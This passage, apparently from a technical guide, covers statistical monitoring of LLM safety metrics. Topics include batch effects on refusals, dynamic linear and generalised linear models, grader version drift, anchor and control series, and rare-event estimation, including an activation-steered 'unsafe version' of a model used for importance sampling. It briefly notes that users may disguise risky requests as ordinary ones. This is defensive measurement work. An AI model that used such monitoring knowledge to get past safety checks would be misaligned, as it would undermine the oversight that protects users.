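*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) measured the effect on safety. The first experiment ran harmful requests and ordinary test questions through three small models at several batch sizes, again at temperature zero. The safety label assigned by an automatic scorer changed in 0.51% of cases. Kadadekar then read 63 candidate changes and judged only 17 to be real, since many of the others were refusals in different words. That lowered the estimated rate to about 0.16%. In a larger set of 15 models, the automatically scored rate ranged from zero to 2.39%. The changes partly cancelled out, since 159 went from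 compliance to refusal and 81 went the other way.

In the running example, a rate of 0.16% would move the share of unsafe answers by at most 0.16 percentage points between quiet and busy hours, and only if all the changes were in the same direction. That is a daily wave with an amplitude of 0.08 points. At 400 prompts a day, the operator would need almost ten years of probes for an 80% chance of detecting it. The operator can leave an effect this small out of the model. An operator whose system resembles the most fragile of the 15 models would have more reason to check.

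Larger effects could arise if busy periods change more than the batch size. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compares the same models' accuracy on a mathematics test across four serving programs. The gap between the best and worst program was 4.55 points for one model but only 0.22 for another. A provider that sent overflow traffic to machines with different software could therefore create a daily cycle without changing the model. Nothing in the GPT-4o data shows that this happened.

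### What a better test would need

A stronger study would choose its frequencies in advance. With a single planned test for a 24-hour wave, the 6,930 answers in the GPT-4o study would have given an 80% chance of detecting an amplitude of about 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points. Testing a few planned frequencies requires only a mild correction for multiple testing. To search the whole spectrum instead, researchers can record the tallest peak in each shuffled series and use the 95th percentile of those peaks as the significance threshold.

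They should also check whether the pattern predicts new data. They could fit a DLM with a cycle to the first six weeks and use it to forecast the next six. If its forecasts are no better than the local-level model's, the cycle isn't worth including, even if it was statistically significant in the first six weeks.

For a safety metric, the test would use many prompts in a different random order each day. Rounding at large batch sizes might consistently push the answer to a single question in one direction, but such shifts tend to cancel out over hundreds of prompts. The test would also need a larger sample, because with 6,930 answers and an unsafe rate of 5%, a daily wave would need an amplitude of about 1.15 percentage points to have an 80% chance of being detected.

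To find the cause, the researchers would have to measure load as well as time. They can't see a provider's servers, but they can record how long each reply takes. If load lowers quality, scores should be worse when replies are slow, including on unusual days such as public holidays. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *Is it normal that the same exact query would return wildly different ...* recommends logging the fingerprint that the company's interface returns with replies from newer models. This fingerprint is meant to reveal changes to the system behind the replies, so the researchers could compare answers given at different hours under the same fingerprint.

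As a control, the researchers could also run an open model on their own hardware at a fixed batch size and send it the same prompts on the same schedule. A cycle in both series would suggest that the test equipment or the grader was the cause. An operator that hosts its own model can also vary the batch size. Kadadekar did this with 55 cases that had changed before, and 22 changed again with standard routines, but none did with routines unaffected by batch size. Those routines are slower. In a speed test by Thinking Machines, an improved version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

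Until such a study finds a cycle, an operator that spreads a fixed probe set over the day has little reason to add a daily or weekly component to its dynamic linear model by default.

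## Coefficients that change: separating the model from its users and graders

A sample of real conversations can have a daily cycle even if a fixed probe set has none, because people who use a system at night may ask for other things than those who use it by day. Suppose a chatbot gives unsafe answers to 10% of risky requests and 1% of ordinary ones, whatever the hour. Risky requests make up 20% of the traffic by day and 40% at night. The overall unsafe rate is then

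0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.8%

by day and

0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 1% = 4.6%

at night, although the system behaves the same throughout.

If the operator scores the same number of conversations from day and night, a dynamic linear model with a level and a daily cycle will estimate a level of 3.7% and a cycle that adds 0.9 percentage points at night and subtracts 0.9 by day. This correctly describes what users received. But if the share of risky requests later rises to 30% by day and 50% at night, the day and night rates become 3.7% and 5.5%, and the estimated level drifts up 0.9 points to 4.6%, even though the system treats each kind of request as before.

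### Holding the mix of requests fixed

The operator can avoid this by tracking risky and ordinary conversations separately. Both series stay flat, at 10% and 1%. To get a single number, the operator can weight the two rates by a fixed reference mix. If 30% of the requests in that mix are risky, the reweighted rate is 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 1% = 3.7%, both day and night, before and after the shift in users.

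Reweighting also changes the noise. If the two groups contain n₁ and n₂ answers, with unsafe rates p₁ and p₂ and fixed weights w₁ and w₂, the variance of the reweighted rate is

w₁²p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + w₂²p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂.

For 400 daytime answers, 80 of them to risky requests, the standard deviation is 1.08 points, compared with 0.82 for the raw rate. For 400 nighttime answers, 160 of them to risky requests, it is 0.84 points, compared with 1.05 for the raw rate. The filter can handle these differences by using a different V for each reading.

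At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues break down one daily sample by country, content age and other attributes. They store each sampled item's views in each segment, so an analyst can choose a new breakdown later without relabelling anything.

The sorting has to be accurate. Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of risky requests and wrongly marks 5% of ordinary ones as risky. The reweighted rate is then 3.4% by day and 3.9% at night, so about 30% of the false difference remains. At night, a larger share of the requests in the "ordinary" group are risky ones that the classifier missed.

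### The mix as a regression term

Sometimes the operator knows the overall share of risky requests but not which of the scored conversations were risky. Dynamic regression can still adjust for the mix by putting the share into F:

yₜ = μₜ + βₜ(xₜ − 0.3) + vₜ.

The coefficient βₜ is the gap between the unsafe rates for risky and ordinary requests, and xₜ is the share of requests that are risky. Subtracting 0.3 from xₜ makes the level μₜ the unsafe rate at the reference mix. In the example, μ is 3.7% and β is 9 percentage points, so the unsafe rate is 3.7 − 0.9 = 2.8% by day and 3.7 + 0.9 = 4.6% at night.

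The state is (μₜ, βₜ) and F is (1, xₜ − 0.3). Petris and colleagues describe the identity matrix as a common choice for G, under which each coefficient follows a random walk.

The filter updates β the same way it updates a slope or a cycle term. Suppose the prior variance is 0.239 for the level and 4 for β, the two are uncorrelated, and V is 1.10. At night xₜ − 0.3 is 0.1, so the forecast variance is 0.239 + 0.1² × 4 + 1.10 = 1.379. The gains are 0.239/1.379 = 0.173 for the level and 0.1 × 4/1.379 = 0.290 for β. A reading 2 points above the forecast therefore raises the level by 0.35 points and β by 0.58. By day xₜ − 0.3 is −0.1, so a reading above the forecast raises the level but lowers β.

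Learning β this way takes a lot of data. With 200 conversations in each half of the day, the difference between the night and day rates has a standard deviation of 1.9 points. Dividing that by 0.2, the difference in risky share, gives β a standard error of 9.4 points after one day and 1.7 after 30 days. If the operator knows which of the 400 conversations were risky, the standard error after one day is 2.8 points, and reaching that precision without knowing would take about 11 times as much data.

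Sorting also protects against a second error. If heavy server load made all answers worse at night, the regression would attribute the effect to risky requests, because their share also rises at night. In sorted data, the unsafe rate would rise at night within both groups.

To forecast, the operator also has to predict the mix. An error of 5 percentage points in next month's risky share would shift the forecast by 0.45 points.

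### When the effect of the mix changes

A constant β is enough as long as the system responds to each kind of request as before. Suppose an update instead raises the unsafe rate for risky requests from 10% to 16% and leaves the rate for ordinary requests at 1%. The table compares this case with the original case and with the shift towards riskier users.

| Method | Original situation | Riskier users | System worse on risky requests |
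|---|---|---|---|
| Raw rate, day and night | 2.8%, 4.6% | 3.7%, 5.5% | 4.0%, 7.0% |
| Level and cycle | 3.7% ± 0.9 | 4.6% ± 0.9 | 5.5% ± 1.5 |
| Rate at a fixed 30% mix | 3.7% | 3.7% | 5.5% |
| Separate rates, risky and ordinary | 10%, 1% | 10%, 1% | 16%, 1% |
| Regression with moving β | μ = 3.7%, β = 9 | μ = 3.7%, β = 9 | μ = 5.5%, β = 15 |

After the update, a regression that held β at 9 would forecast 4.6% by day and 6.4% at night. The actual rates are 0.6 points lower by day and 0.6 points higher at night, so the forecast errors would form a false daily cycle, which disappears when β is allowed to change.

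A moving β can also reveal changes that cancel out at the reference mix. If the rate for risky requests fell to 6.5% while the rate for ordinary ones rose to 2.5%, the reweighted rate would stay at 3.7%. The increase in failures on ordinary requests would show up only in β, which would drop from 9 to 4, or in the two separate series.

### Adding the model and grader versions

The same equation can include the version of the model and of the grader:

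yₜ = μₜ + βₜ(xₜ − 0.3) + γmₜ + δgₜ + vₜ.

The indicator mₜ is 0 under the old model version and 1 under the new one, and gₜ does the same for the grader. F is now (1, xₜ − 0.3, mₜ, gₜ), so the state has four entries. The coefficient γ is the step change due to the new model, and δ is the step change due to the new grader. Each later version needs its own indicator.

A constant δ is only an approximation. Let r be the share of unsafe answers that a grader catches and f the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. If the true unsafe rate is p, the measured rate is

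rp + f(1 − p).

Suppose the old grader has recall r = 95% and false-positive rate f = 1%, and the new one has r = 85% and f = 3%. At a true rate of 5%, switching graders raises the measured rate from 5.7% to 7.1%, a shift of 1.4 points. At a true rate of 10%, the shift is 0.8 points.

An operator who knows r and f can recover the true rate as (measured rate − f)/(r − f), a correction that Rogan and Gladen published for screening tests in 1978. Dobi and colleagues normally report the uncorrected rate and apply the correction when f exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate. The new grader's f in the example is far above that threshold. Any error in the estimate of f carries over into the corrected rate. If f is estimated at 3% from 1,000 human-checked safe answers, its standard error is 0.54 points, which leaves an error of about 0.6 points in the corrected rate. That error stays the same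 from day to day, so it biases the level without creating drift.

### How much graders change between versions

The largest recent shifts come from grading that involves more judgement than most safety labelling. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had successive models review submissions to a machine-learning conference. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.5, the share of papers rated acceptable fell by 52 percentage points on 183 randomly drawn submissions. In a smaller sample, the two versions ranked papers quite similarly (correlation 0.73), so they differed mainly in their threshold for acceptance. Telling both versions that about 30% of submissions are accepted didn't narrow the gap, which was 79 points in that test.

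Safety graders also score the same conversations differently. *MUSE* (2026), which describes a platform for safety testing, compared GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 as graders on the same 190 conversation turns with the same grading prompt. GPT-4o marked 12.1% of the turns as compliance with a harmful request, and GPT-5.2 marked 4.7%. An operator who switched from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 would have seen the measured unsafe rate fall by more than half.

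Even small edits to the grader's instructions can change its verdicts. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), adding irrelevant details such as version numbers to the written safety policy changed 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe. The operator should therefore treat an edited grading prompt as a new grader version.

A new version of a grader can be more lenient than the old one, and it can also change how far apart it scores weak and strong work. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared successive versions of three open models on research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was about a third of a standard deviation more lenient than Qwen 3.5. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. The newer version of Mistral Small gave 93% of proposals the same score, although its written comments still distinguished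 between them.

Zhang and Yang propose testing a new grader with about 200 calls before using it. The operator first checks whether the scores have collapsed onto one value, then whether the order of the items has changed more than it does when the same version grades them twice, and finally whether only the average has moved. The operator shouldn't use a grader whose scores have collapsed, and has to regrade the old answers if the order has changed. A single coefficient δ is suitable only if the average alone has moved.

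### What the series can't separate

If the model and the grader change on the same day, mₜ and gₜ are always equal, and the readings depend only on γ + δ. The filter will still print an estimate for each coefficient, but only the operator's starting assumptions determine how it divides the sum between them. Suppose both coefficients start with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 point, and the metric jumps by 2 points. However much data follows, the filter will assign 1 point to each, with a standard deviation of at least 0.7. If the operator had started with a standard deviation of 0.5 for δ, the filter would assign 1.6 points to γ and 0.4 to δ.

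Changing only the grader, with no overlap, is less damaging but still leaves a large uncertainty in δ. In the running example, the readings before the changeover give the old level with a variance of 0.199, and the readings after it give the new level with the same variance. The level's overnight step adds 0.04. The estimate of δ therefore has a variance of 0.438, or a standard deviation of 0.66 points. Waiting longer doesn't reduce this, because readings from months later contain almost no information about the level on the day of the change.

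Users may also adapt to the system. Suppose the update that raised the unsafe rate for risky requests to 16% also attracts people looking for such answers, and the average risky share rises from 30% to 40%. The raw rate then rises from 3.7% to 7.0%, while the rate at the fixed mix rises to 5.5%. The remaining 1.5 points appear to come from the users, although the update caused them too. The raw rate includes these points, so it better measures the harm that followed the update, while the fixed-mix rate better measures how the system treats a given request.

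Users may also learn to phrase risky requests so that they look ordinary. The unsafe rate for ordinary requests would then rise, just as it would if the system had become worse at handling them.

### Overlapping graders

The operator can measure δ much more precisely by having both graders score the same answers, because the level is then identical for both. Suppose the new grader alone flags 2.7% of answers and the old one alone flags 1.3%, a net shift of 1.4 points. The variance of the estimated shift from n answers is

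(0.027 + 0.013 − 0.014²)/n.

A week of overlap, with 2,800 answers, gives a standard deviation of 0.38 points, which is smaller than any amount of data without overlap can give.

The operator can do this without the old grader if it has stored past answers with their old labels, because the new grader can score those answers again. Thirty days of stored answers would reduce the standard deviation to 0.18 points. Not needing the old grader matters because providers withdraw old versions, sometimes at short notice. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the essay-grading study reported in *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026).

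However, stored answers come from the old model, and a grader may behave differently on answers from the new one. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) identifies this as one reason safety graders lose accuracy on models other than the one used to validate them. When both the model and the grader are changing, the operator can check for this by having each grader score answers from each model.

| | Old grader | New grader |
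|---|---|---|
| Old model | 5.0% | 6.4% |
| New model | 5.5% | 7.3% |

In this invented example, the published rate would rise from 5.0% to 7.3%. Averaged over both models, the new grader adds (1.4 + 1.8)/2 = 1.6 points. Averaged over both graders, the new model adds (0.5 + 0.9)/2 = 0.7 points. Together, the two effects account for the full 2.3-point rise. Regrading only the old model's answers would have given a grader effect of 1.4 points. Guo used the same kind of crossed design to separate the text of a review from the rating a model gives it.

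### A regraded anchor set

Overlap works when the operator knows that the grader is changing. To catch unannounced changes, the operator can keep an anchor set, a fixed collection of stored answers, and have the current grader score it again at regular intervals. The answers never change, so apart from random variation only the grader can move the result. The DLM then has two observation equations:

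yₜ = μₜ + δₜ + vₜ

aₜ = a₀ + δₜ + uₜ,

where yₜ is the measured rate on the probe set, aₜ is the share of anchor answers that the grader flags and a₀ is that share at the start. The second equation measures the grader's shift, and the filter removes it from the first. The noise uₜ is small because it comes only from the grader's own inconsistency. If the grader flags 8 of 400 anchor answers half the time and is consistent on the rest, uₜ has a standard deviation of 0.35 points, about a third of the noise in a probe reading.

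Sunkavalli shows how well anchoring can work. All five grader version changes in the study shifted the scores, and the step from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered them by 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. Calibrating each version on 100 human-scored essays reduced that false decline to about zero, with a standard deviation of 6.6 points. Scoring 20 essays with both versions detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Yes-or-no safety labels contain less information than essay scores. At the disagreement rates above, the operator would need about 1,600 answers for an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 1.4 points.

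Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tested whether anchors, which are answers that humans have already rated, can be used to identify which part of a pipeline has changed. The main alarm monitored the quality ratings of new chatbot answers, and a second alarm monitored the grader's ratings of 200 anchors. If the anchor alarm went off before the main alarm or soon after it, the procedure attributed the change to the grader. Li made a real grader harsher by changing its prompt. With one anchor check for every five new answers, the procedure correctly attributed the change to the grader in 110 of 120 runs. In an earlier test with a simulated change, 50 anchors and one check for every 20 answers, it wrongly attributed the change to the system in 98 of 120 runs, because the main alarm went off long before there was enough evidence from the anchors.

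In half of these runs the system itself also declined, and Li's rule still counts a verdict of "grader" as correct. After correcting for the grader, the operator still has to check whether the system has changed.

The shift on the anchors may also differ from the shift on new answers. When Zhang and Yang replaced GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5, the grader became stricter by 0.45 standard deviations on the anchors but by 0.73 on a larger pool. For Gemma, the anchors showed a shift of 0.30, which overstated the 0.11 shift on the pool. An anchor set should therefore resemble current answers. The operator can replace a few anchors at a time and have the same grader version score the old and new sets on the day of the exchange.

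### Control series

Running a probe set alongside traffic sampling separates changes in the system from changes in its users, but not from changes in the grader or the test software. To separate those too, the operator can send the same prompts to a pinned reference model, ideally an open model that the operator stores and runs on its own hardware. If the reference model's unsafe rate changes, the cause must be the grader or the test equipment.

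Each likely cause then leaves a different pattern:

| Cause | Traffic sample | Probe set | Reference model | Anchor set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier requests | Rises | Flat | Flat | Flat |
| Less safe system | Rises | Rises | Flat | Flat |
| Stricter grader | Rises | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Fault in the probe software | Flat | Rises | Rises | Flat |

Subtracting the reference model's daily rate from the system's would double the noise variance to 2.38 and raise the standard deviation of the estimated level from 0.45 to 0.54 points. A joint DLM loses less precision because it treats the grader's effect as a rarely changing term that both series share, which lets it average many days of the reference series.

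Developers often test older models alongside a new one, but without keeping the older models at a fixed version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) compares the new model with three predecessors on the same safety tests. In the sexual content category, the share of acceptable answers fell from 0.857 for GPT-5.3 Instant to 0.806 for the new model, a statistically significant change. Testing the models together avoids comparing scores from different dates. But the older models' scores come from their latest versions, so they may differ from those OpenAI published at launch. A reader who compares GPT-5.3 Instant's scores in two system cards can't tell whether the model or the test has changed.

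None of these controls measures how users respond to an update. To measure that, the operator could keep a randomly chosen tenth of users on the old version for several weeks and score both groups with the same grader. The difference in their raw unsafe rates would include the effect of any change the update causes in what people ask. It would miss some of that effect if users of the new version shared their tricks with users of the old one.

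## Proportions and rare events

The running example has about 20 unsafe answers a day, enough for the normal distribution to be a fair approximation. Severe failures are usually much rarer. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes an OpenAI estimate from October 2025 that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of emergencies related to psychosis or mania. That figure describes users rather than the model's failures, and failures in answering such messages must be rarer still. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* adds that at such low rates, small differences in measurement can significantly change the reported numbers.

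Suppose an operator grades 2,000 answers a day and 1 in 10,000 breaks a rule. The expected number of violations is 0.2 a day, or one every five days. About 82% of days have none, 16% have one and 1.8% have two or more.

### Where the normal model fails

The daily reading, in violations per 10,000 answers, can only be 0, 5, 10 and so on. It has a mean of 1 and a variance of 5, so its standard deviation is 2.24. A normal 95% interval for the reading runs from −3.4 to 5.4. With the running example's gain of 0.167, the interval for the level runs from −0.8 to 2.8. Both intervals include negative values, which are impossible for a rate.

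Cutting the interval off at zero doesn't fix its upper end. Two violations in a day give a reading of 10, 3.7 standard deviations above the forecast. The normal model predicts this about once in 8,000 days, but it actually happens about once in 57.

The variance V also depends on the rate, doubling when the rate doubles, so a fixed V is wrong as soon as the level moves. Computing V from each day's own reading is worse. On a day without violations, p(1 − p)/n is zero, the gain becomes 1, and the filter sets its estimate of the level to exactly zero. The problem is milder at a level of 5%. With 400 prompts, a reading of 3% would get a gain of 0.25 and a reading of 7% only 0.13, which would bias the estimate downwards. Computing V from the forecast level avoids this bias.

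### The dynamic generalised linear model

West, Harrison and Migon (1985), in *Dynamic Generalized Linear Models and Bayesian Forecasting*, kept the evolving state of the DLM but replaced the normal observation. In a dynamic generalised linear model (DGLM) for proportions, the number of violations yₜ among nₜ answers has a binomial distribution with probability πₜ, and

log(πₜ/(1 − πₜ)) = F′θₜ

θₜ = Gθₜ₋₁ + ωₜ.

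The logit, on the left of the first equation, maps the range from 0 to 1 onto the whole number line, so the state can take any value while πₜ stays between 0 and 1. For counts without a fixed maximum, the analyst can instead use a Poisson distribution and model the logarithm of its mean. At 1 violation in 10,000 answers, the two models are practically identical.

Effects that add on the logit scale multiply the odds, π/(1 − π), which for rare events are almost the same as the rate. A weekly cycle that adds 0.1 to the logit on Mondays raises that day's rate by about 10%, whether the rate is otherwise 1 or 5 per 10,000. Adding 0.69 to the logit doubles the rate.

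The Kalman filter is no longer exact, because a normal prior for the logit and a binomial count don't combine into a simple posterior. A beta prior for the probability of a violation does combine simply with a binomial count. Its two parameters, α and β, act like counts of earlier violations and safe answers, and after y violations among n answers they become α + y and β + n − y. The posterior is then also a beta distribution, and statisticians call a prior with this property conjugate. West and colleagues switch to a beta distribution for the update and then convert the result back to the state.

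Berry and West (2018), in *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series*, set out the steps. The prior mean aₜ and variance Rₜ of the state come from the usual formulas, and they give the logit a mean f = F′aₜ and a variance q = F′RₜF. The analyst chooses α and β so that the beta distribution has the same mean and variance on the logit scale:

f = ψ(α) − ψ(β)

q = ψ′(α) + ψ′(β).

Here ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the logarithm for large numbers, and ψ′ is its derivative. A computer solves the two equations numerically. After adding the day's counts to α and β, the analyst uses the same formulas to get a new mean f* and variance q* for the logit. The last step passes the change back to the state:

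mₜ = aₜ + RₜF(f* − f)/q

Cₜ = Rₜ − RₜFF′Rₜ(1 − q*/q)/q.

If the level is the only hidden quantity, these reduce to m = f* and C = q*. With more components, the covariances in R divide the change among them, as in the DLM.

Suppose the logit has a prior mean of −9.26 and a variance of 0.105. The matching parameters are α = 10 and β = 99,990, equivalent to having seen 10 violations in 100,000 answers. The forecast probability of two or more violations is 1.9%, close to the true 1.8%. If one violation occurs, α becomes 11 and β becomes 101,989. The mean of the logit rises to −9.18, which raises the rate by about 8%, and the variance of the logit falls to 0.095. On a day without violations, the estimated rate falls by 2% and the variance of the logit hardly changes, because relative uncertainty about a rare rate depends almost entirely on the number of violations seen.

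### Simulation and variational methods

This update is approximate because it keeps only the mean and variance of the state and treats the rate as if it had a beta distribution. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) avoids both approximations by drawing thousands of possible histories of the state from the posterior distribution. Alves, Migon and colleagues (2022), in *An Efficient Sequential Approach for k-Parametric Dynamic Generalised Linear Models*, point out that MCMC requires a lot of computing and loses sequential updating, since the analyst normally has to rerun it on the whole series when a new reading arrives. For a single metric with one reading a day, a rerun is practical, and an occasional one is a good check on the faster method. Berry and West forecast sales of many items in many supermarkets, where daily reruns would be impractical.

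Variational methods approximate the posterior with the closest member of a simple family of distributions. They can be very fast, but some understate the uncertainty. *Logistic Variational Bayes Revisited* (2024) reports a test on logistic regressions without a time component, in which a variational method took 0.6 seconds and MCMC almost 11 minutes. The fast method's 95% intervals contained the true values only about 72% of the time, compared with 95% for MCMC. A slower variational method took just over two minutes and matched MCMC.

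Alves and colleagues keep the conjugate update but choose the matching distribution that minimises a measure of distance from the prior that the state implies. They report estimates and uncertainty comparable to those from simulation. Their method, available in the R package kDGLM, also handles outcomes with several categories, so an operator could track full refusals, partial answers and full compliance in one model.

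### Discounting the counts

If the level is the only component, the operator can stay with the beta distribution throughout. Each night, multiply both parameters by a discount factor δ, and the next day add the new counts:

αₜ = δαₜ₋₁ + yₜ

βₜ = δβₜ₋₁ + nₜ − yₜ.

The estimated rate is αₜ/(αₜ + βₜ). Multiplying both parameters by δ leaves this estimate unchanged but makes it less certain. In the worked update, a δ of 0.98 would reduce α from 11 to 10.78 overnight. A DGLM loses almost the same amount of information if W is 0.002 on the logit scale, meaning the rate typically changes by 4.5% a night.

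For Poisson counts, the discount rule is exact under a model described in *Scalable Bayesian modeling, monitoring and analysis of dynamic network flow data* (2016), in which a random factor with mean 1 multiplies the rate at each step. The rate then has a gamma distribution, the Poisson counterpart of the beta, before and after every reading.

Triantafyllopoulos (2008), in *Dynamic generalized linear models for non-Gaussian time series forecasting*, describes an older rule by Smith, which gets the next day's prior by raising the posterior density to the power δ. For a beta distribution, this multiplies each parameter by δ and then adds 1 − δ. The addition is negligible with 20 violations a day, but with 0.2 a day the extra 0.02 raises the long-run estimate by 10%, from 1.0 to 1.1 per 10,000. The rule's advantage is that it stops α from shrinking towards zero during a long quiet period, when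 plain discounting would make the operator too confident that the rate is near zero.

With 2,000 answers a day and δ = 0.98, α + β settles at 2,000/0.02 = 100,000 answers, and α averages 0.2/0.02 = 10 violations. For α = 10, the 95% interval for the rate runs from 0.48 to 1.71 per 10,000. The upper end is 3.6 times the lower end, even with months of data. The table shows the trade-off between precision and speed.

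| δ | Effective answers | Effective violations | 95% interval (per 10,000) | Days to adjust halfway to a new rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 20,000 | 2 | 0.12 to 2.79 | 7 |
| 0.98 | 100,000 | 10 | 0.48 to 1.71 | 34 |
| 0.99 | 200,000 | 20 | 0.61 to 1.48 | 69 |
| 0.995 | 400,000 | 40 | 0.71 to 1.33 | 138 |

### How long a doubling stays hidden

Suppose the rate doubles overnight to 2 per 10,000. With δ = 0.98, the expected value of α after k days is

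20 − 10 × 0.98ᵏ.

The 95% interval lies entirely above the old rate once α passes about 17.1, which takes 62 days on average. Even after α settles around its new average of 20, it falls below 17.1 by chance on about one day in five.

A different filter would not detect the doubling much faster, because the data contain too little information. Suppose the operator knows the old rate exactly and counts violations. The expected count over 60 days is 12 at the old rate and 24 at the new one. A threshold of 20 has a 2% chance of a false detection and an 82% chance of catching the doubling. If the operator has to estimate the old rate from the same kind of data, a similar test needs almost four months of data before the change and four months after it. In the running example, a doubling from 5% to 10% would stand out on the first day.

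Even showing that a failure exists can take weeks. If violations occur at rate p, the chance of seeing none in n answers is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the operator therefore needs 30,000 answers, or 15 days of grading, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation. OpenAI gives the same rule for a test in which it regenerated the final reply in about 100,000 public conversations with each of five models. A failure with a true rate of 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample that size.

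These figures assume a perfect grader. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) calculates that ruling out a violation rate of 5% takes 59 transcripts if the grader catches every violation and 119 if it misses half. The same miss rate would extend the operator's 15 days to 30. The paper's calculation assumes that somebody verifies each reported violation. Verification is essential for rare events, because a grader that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless answers would produce two false alarms a day, compared with one real violation every five days. A person can easily check two or three flagged answers a day.

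### When violations come in clusters

If several answers share a cause, the daily count varies more than the binomial and Poisson models allow, which statisticians call overdispersion.

Repeated prompts are one source. Suppose the operator draws 400 new prompts each day and sends each one five times. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike the answers to one prompt are, from 0 for no similarity to 1 for identical outcomes. With R answers per prompt, the variance is larger than the binomial formula gives by a factor called the design effect:

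1 + (R − 1)ρ.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured ρ for 16 models on 99 coding problems, with five runs per problem (*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*). The median was 0.74, which gives a design effect of almost 4. Intervals that treated all the runs as independent were about half as wide as they should have been for conclusions about new problems, and about twice as wide as necessary for conclusions about the same 99 problems.

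Answers to the same prompt may be less correlated when violations are rare. If p, the probability of an unsafe answer, varies between prompts and has a tiny average, the correlation ρ is approximately the average of p² divided by the average of p. This ratio is the probability that a second answer to a prompt is unsafe if the first one was. If 1 prompt in 100 fails 1% of the time and the rest never fail, the overall rate is 1 in 10,000, ρ is about 0.01, and the design effect for five answers per prompt is 1.04. If 1 prompt in 10,000 always fails and the rest never do, the overall rate is the same, but ρ is 1 and the design effect is 5. The operator can estimate ρ by resending every prompt that has produced a violation and measuring how often the new answers are unsafe.

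Tests with few samples per prompt make it hard to tell these cases apart. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* reports that, for several models, a large majority of prompts showed no failures in such a test. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful queries to five models 10,000 times each. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the queries when it answered each once with its most likely words, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them in 10,000 random samples. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. The risk was therefore concentrated in fewer queries for Olmo-3-7B than for Llama-3.1-8B.

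Violations in live traffic may cluster because one user repeats a successful trick or the trick spreads online. If violations always came in groups of four, the variance of the count would be four times the Poisson value. The ten effective violations would amount to 2.5 independent incidents, and the interval would widen from 0.48–1.71 to about 0.17–2.57 per 10,000. Detecting a doubling would take about 240 days instead of 60.

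Berry and West handle overdispersion by adding a random effect, drawn anew each day, to the log rate. This effect makes little difference when counts are this low. With an expected count of 0.2 and a log-rate variance of 0.1, the forecast variance is 0.204, and doubling the log-rate variance raises it only to 0.208. Their count mixture model suits bursts better. One part tracks whether a day has any violations, and the other tracks the number on days with at least one, so a large burst doesn't inflate the estimate of how often bursts begin. A simpler approach is to group violations that involve the same user or trick into incidents and count those.

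### Pooling and longer windows

Combining related metrics gives more events. Five categories with a rate of 1 per 10,000 each would together produce one violation a day if they don't overlap. If a common cause doubled all five rates, the operator could detect it in about 12 days, instead of the 60 needed with a single category. But if only one category doubled, the total would rise by just 20%, and detecting that would take about 215 days, much longer than if the operator tracked that category alone. Pooling works only for changes that the categories share. Berry and West use total sales to estimate a shared seasonal pattern and keep a separate model for each product. An operator could similarly share a weekly cycle across categories while keeping a separate level for each.

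A longer window, like a higher δ, makes the estimate more precise but slower to react. Dobi and colleagues compare weekly averages and estimate the smallest relative change they can reliably detect as 0.76 times the half-width of the daily interval, divided by the rate. At Pinterest, this change is typically 5% to 6.5%, with 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day. In the example, the half-width is 4.4 per 10,000 and the formula gives 330%, so the rate would have to more than quadruple for weekly averages to reliably show an increase. The formula's normal approximation is crude for weeks with one or two violations, but a weekly window is clearly too short here.

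### Sampling the risky cases

The operator can also grade more of the items that are likely to be violations. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, weighting the sample by a risk score made the interval about 46% narrower than sampling by views alone. A similar gain would cut the 60 days to about 18. Relying too heavily on the score widens the interval. When they raised the score to the fourth power, the interval became 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because a few low-scoring items then had very large weights in the estimate.

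Angell and colleagues apply the same idea, called importance sampling, to a model's possible answers. They create an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations, and sample k answers from it. If the original model gives answer x a probability of p(x) and the unsafe version gives it q(x), the estimated rate of harmful answers is

(1/k) Σ h(xᵢ)p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. To keep the weights p/q moderate, they blend the two models' word probabilities, or switch to the original model after the first few words. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for rates around 1 in 10,000.

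The unsafe version has to produce every kind of harm that the original can. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls failing to do so under-coverage. Suppose the original model produces two kinds of harmful answer, each with probability 1 in 10,000, and the unsafe version produces the first often but the second only once in 100,000 answers. With 500 samples, the second kind will be absent 99.5% of the time, and the estimate will be about half the true rate. When the second kind does appear, that single answer has a weight of 10 and adds 2 percentage points to the estimate.

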